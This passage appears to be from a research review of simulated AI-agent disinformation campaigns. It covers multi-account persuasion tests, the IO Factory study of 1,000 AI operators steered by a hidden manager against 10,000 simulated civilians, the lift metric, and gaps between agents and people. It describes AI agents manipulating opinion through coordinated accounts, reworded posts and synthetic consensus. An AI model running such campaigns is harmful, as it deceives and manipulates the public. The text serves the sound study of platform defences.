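Going from five routes to ten adds little for a campaign that needs to reach each person only once, but it nearly doubles the chance of success for one that needs two apparent sources. If the platform closes two of five routes, the chance of reaching a person at least once falls by about a fifth, while the chance of reaching them through two apparent sources falls by more than half. Partial removal may therefore work better against rumours that people doubt at first than against those they believe immediately.

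In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) tested whether several sources are more persuasive than a single source when total exposure is the same. Groups of 12 agents discussed platform policies for six rounds. From the second round on, each agent saw one message from the attacker per round. The messages came from one account in half of the attacks and from four accounts in the other half.

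With the main set of four language models, four accounts moved opinion 0.057 points further than one account did on a scale from −3 to 3 (95% interval −0.009 to 0.125). With three larger models, four accounts moved it 0.040 points less than one did (−0.113 to 0.035). Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, so using more accounts had no reliable advantage in itself.

This is evidence against assuming that a thousand accounts are a thousand times as persuasive as one. It doesn't rule out that accounts are more persuasive when they confirm one another, because no agent saw two of the attacker's accounts agreeing in the same feed. The experiment also deliberately removed the extra exposure that extra accounts bring on a real platform.

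### What IO Factory measures

The largest of these simulated campaigns is in *IO Factory*, by Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on Schroeder's paper about AI swarms. In the main tests, 1,000 AI-run operators tried to influence 10,000 simulated civilians. A hidden manager guided the operators through ten phases, from studying the audience to spreading messages and adjusting the plan.

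For each campaign, the researchers ran a matching simulation with the same civilians but no operators or manager. They measured the campaign's effect, called directional lift, as

lift = q × (change in average opinion with the campaign − change without it)

where q is 1 if the campaign wants opinion to rise and −1 if it wants opinion to fall. If trust in public institutions falls from 6.0 to 5.5 with a hostile campaign and from 6.0 to 5.8 without one, the lift is 0.3. This is the kind of measure a test of resistance needs.

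On a scale from 0 to 10, the lift was 0.13 for trust in Russia, 0.13 for support for eating insects and 0.34 for reducing trust in public institutions. Polarisation also rose in each test, unlike in the four-person example where the account was connected to person 4. A change in polarisation, in either direction, is therefore a poor guide to whether a campaign is working.

The simulation can't establish that such campaigns would persuade real people, as Olejnik and colleagues state themselves. A language model judges each post a civilian encounters, and a fixed rule then changes the civilian's opinion:

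change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × personal weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × judge's confidence

Suppose these values are 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 0.1, −1 and 0.8. The civilian's opinion falls by 0.02. With an update rate of 0.2, it would fall by 0.04. The size of the lift therefore depends on numbers the researchers chose in advance, as does the assumption that a persuasive post moves people in the direction it argues for.

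The repetition weight also favours a campaign that rewords its posts, because the weight falls each time a civilian sees the same post but starts at its full value for a new one. If the weight halves each time, five views of one post count as 1.94 views, while single views of five reworded posts count as five. Real people may well respond this way, but the response is built into the simulation, so the results can't be evidence for it.

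IO Factory is more useful for tracing how a campaign reaches its audience. In the main tests, about half of the civilians had an interaction involving an operator. The campaign against public institutions had a larger effect than the other two partly because about 90% of its measured exposures changed an opinion, compared with around 30% for the others.

The published runs test no defences. They use OASIS, a simulated platform that recommends posts based on their popularity and users' interests, according to *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025). Researchers could run each campaign on the same population under an engagement feed and a bridging feed, then compare the lift. The result would still depend on the fixed persuasion rule, but it would show whether bridging reduced exposure once operators had adapted to it.

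### How closely agents resemble people

A simulated agent can write a convincing post without responding to other posts as a person would. Safarpoor Dehkordi's agents are each given a stubbornness score and told that a higher score should limit how far their opinions move, so some of their resistance comes from the prompt. As printed, the prompt also puts the word "Supporting" before every post an agent reads, even posts that oppose the topic. The researchers checked that groups of like-minded extremists didn't quickly drift towards the centre, but this is a much weaker test than comparing the agents with people.

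The best comparison between simulated agents and people comes from *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026), which simulated 13,835 agents and added news to the feeds of all but a control group of 2,447. Agents with the added news engaged with news more than the control group did, in line with an experiment on real users. Even this match is loose, because the human study measured how much news people watched, while the simulation counted likes, comments, reposts and follows.

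Agents also seem to react much more strongly than people to a post's position. In the same simulation, moving two news posts from random places in a 40-post feed to the first and third places increased engagement with news roughly sevenfold. In Chan and Saha's experiment with real people, posts in lower positions got about 40% less engagement. The two designs differ, but a gap this large suggests that simulations may exaggerate the effect of any ranking change, including bridging.

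Agents may also be less influenced by popularity than people are. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents browsed a feed of 48 items, some with visible likes. An item's position determined how much attention it got, but its number of likes did not. If people pay more attention to likes than these agents do, simulations will underestimate the value of a synthetic consensus.

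Other differences between simulated and real users could skew the results in either direction. Törnberg and colleagues note that training makes language models more polite than many social media users, which may make a bridging feed look more civil than it would be in practice. Agents' answers also vary less than people's, according to research cited by Li and Wertz's team. A simulated population with too few stubborn, gullible or easily offended members might be unusually easy or hard to manipulate.

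The attackers were also weaker than those a platform might face now. Safarpoor Dehkordi's manipulators used small models such as GPT-4.1-mini to write short posts that stated an opinion. They didn't study their audience, hold conversations or learn which messages worked. Defences that failed to restore the network against them would probably do no better against a campaign using the strongest current models, unless real people are harder to influence than the simulated users.
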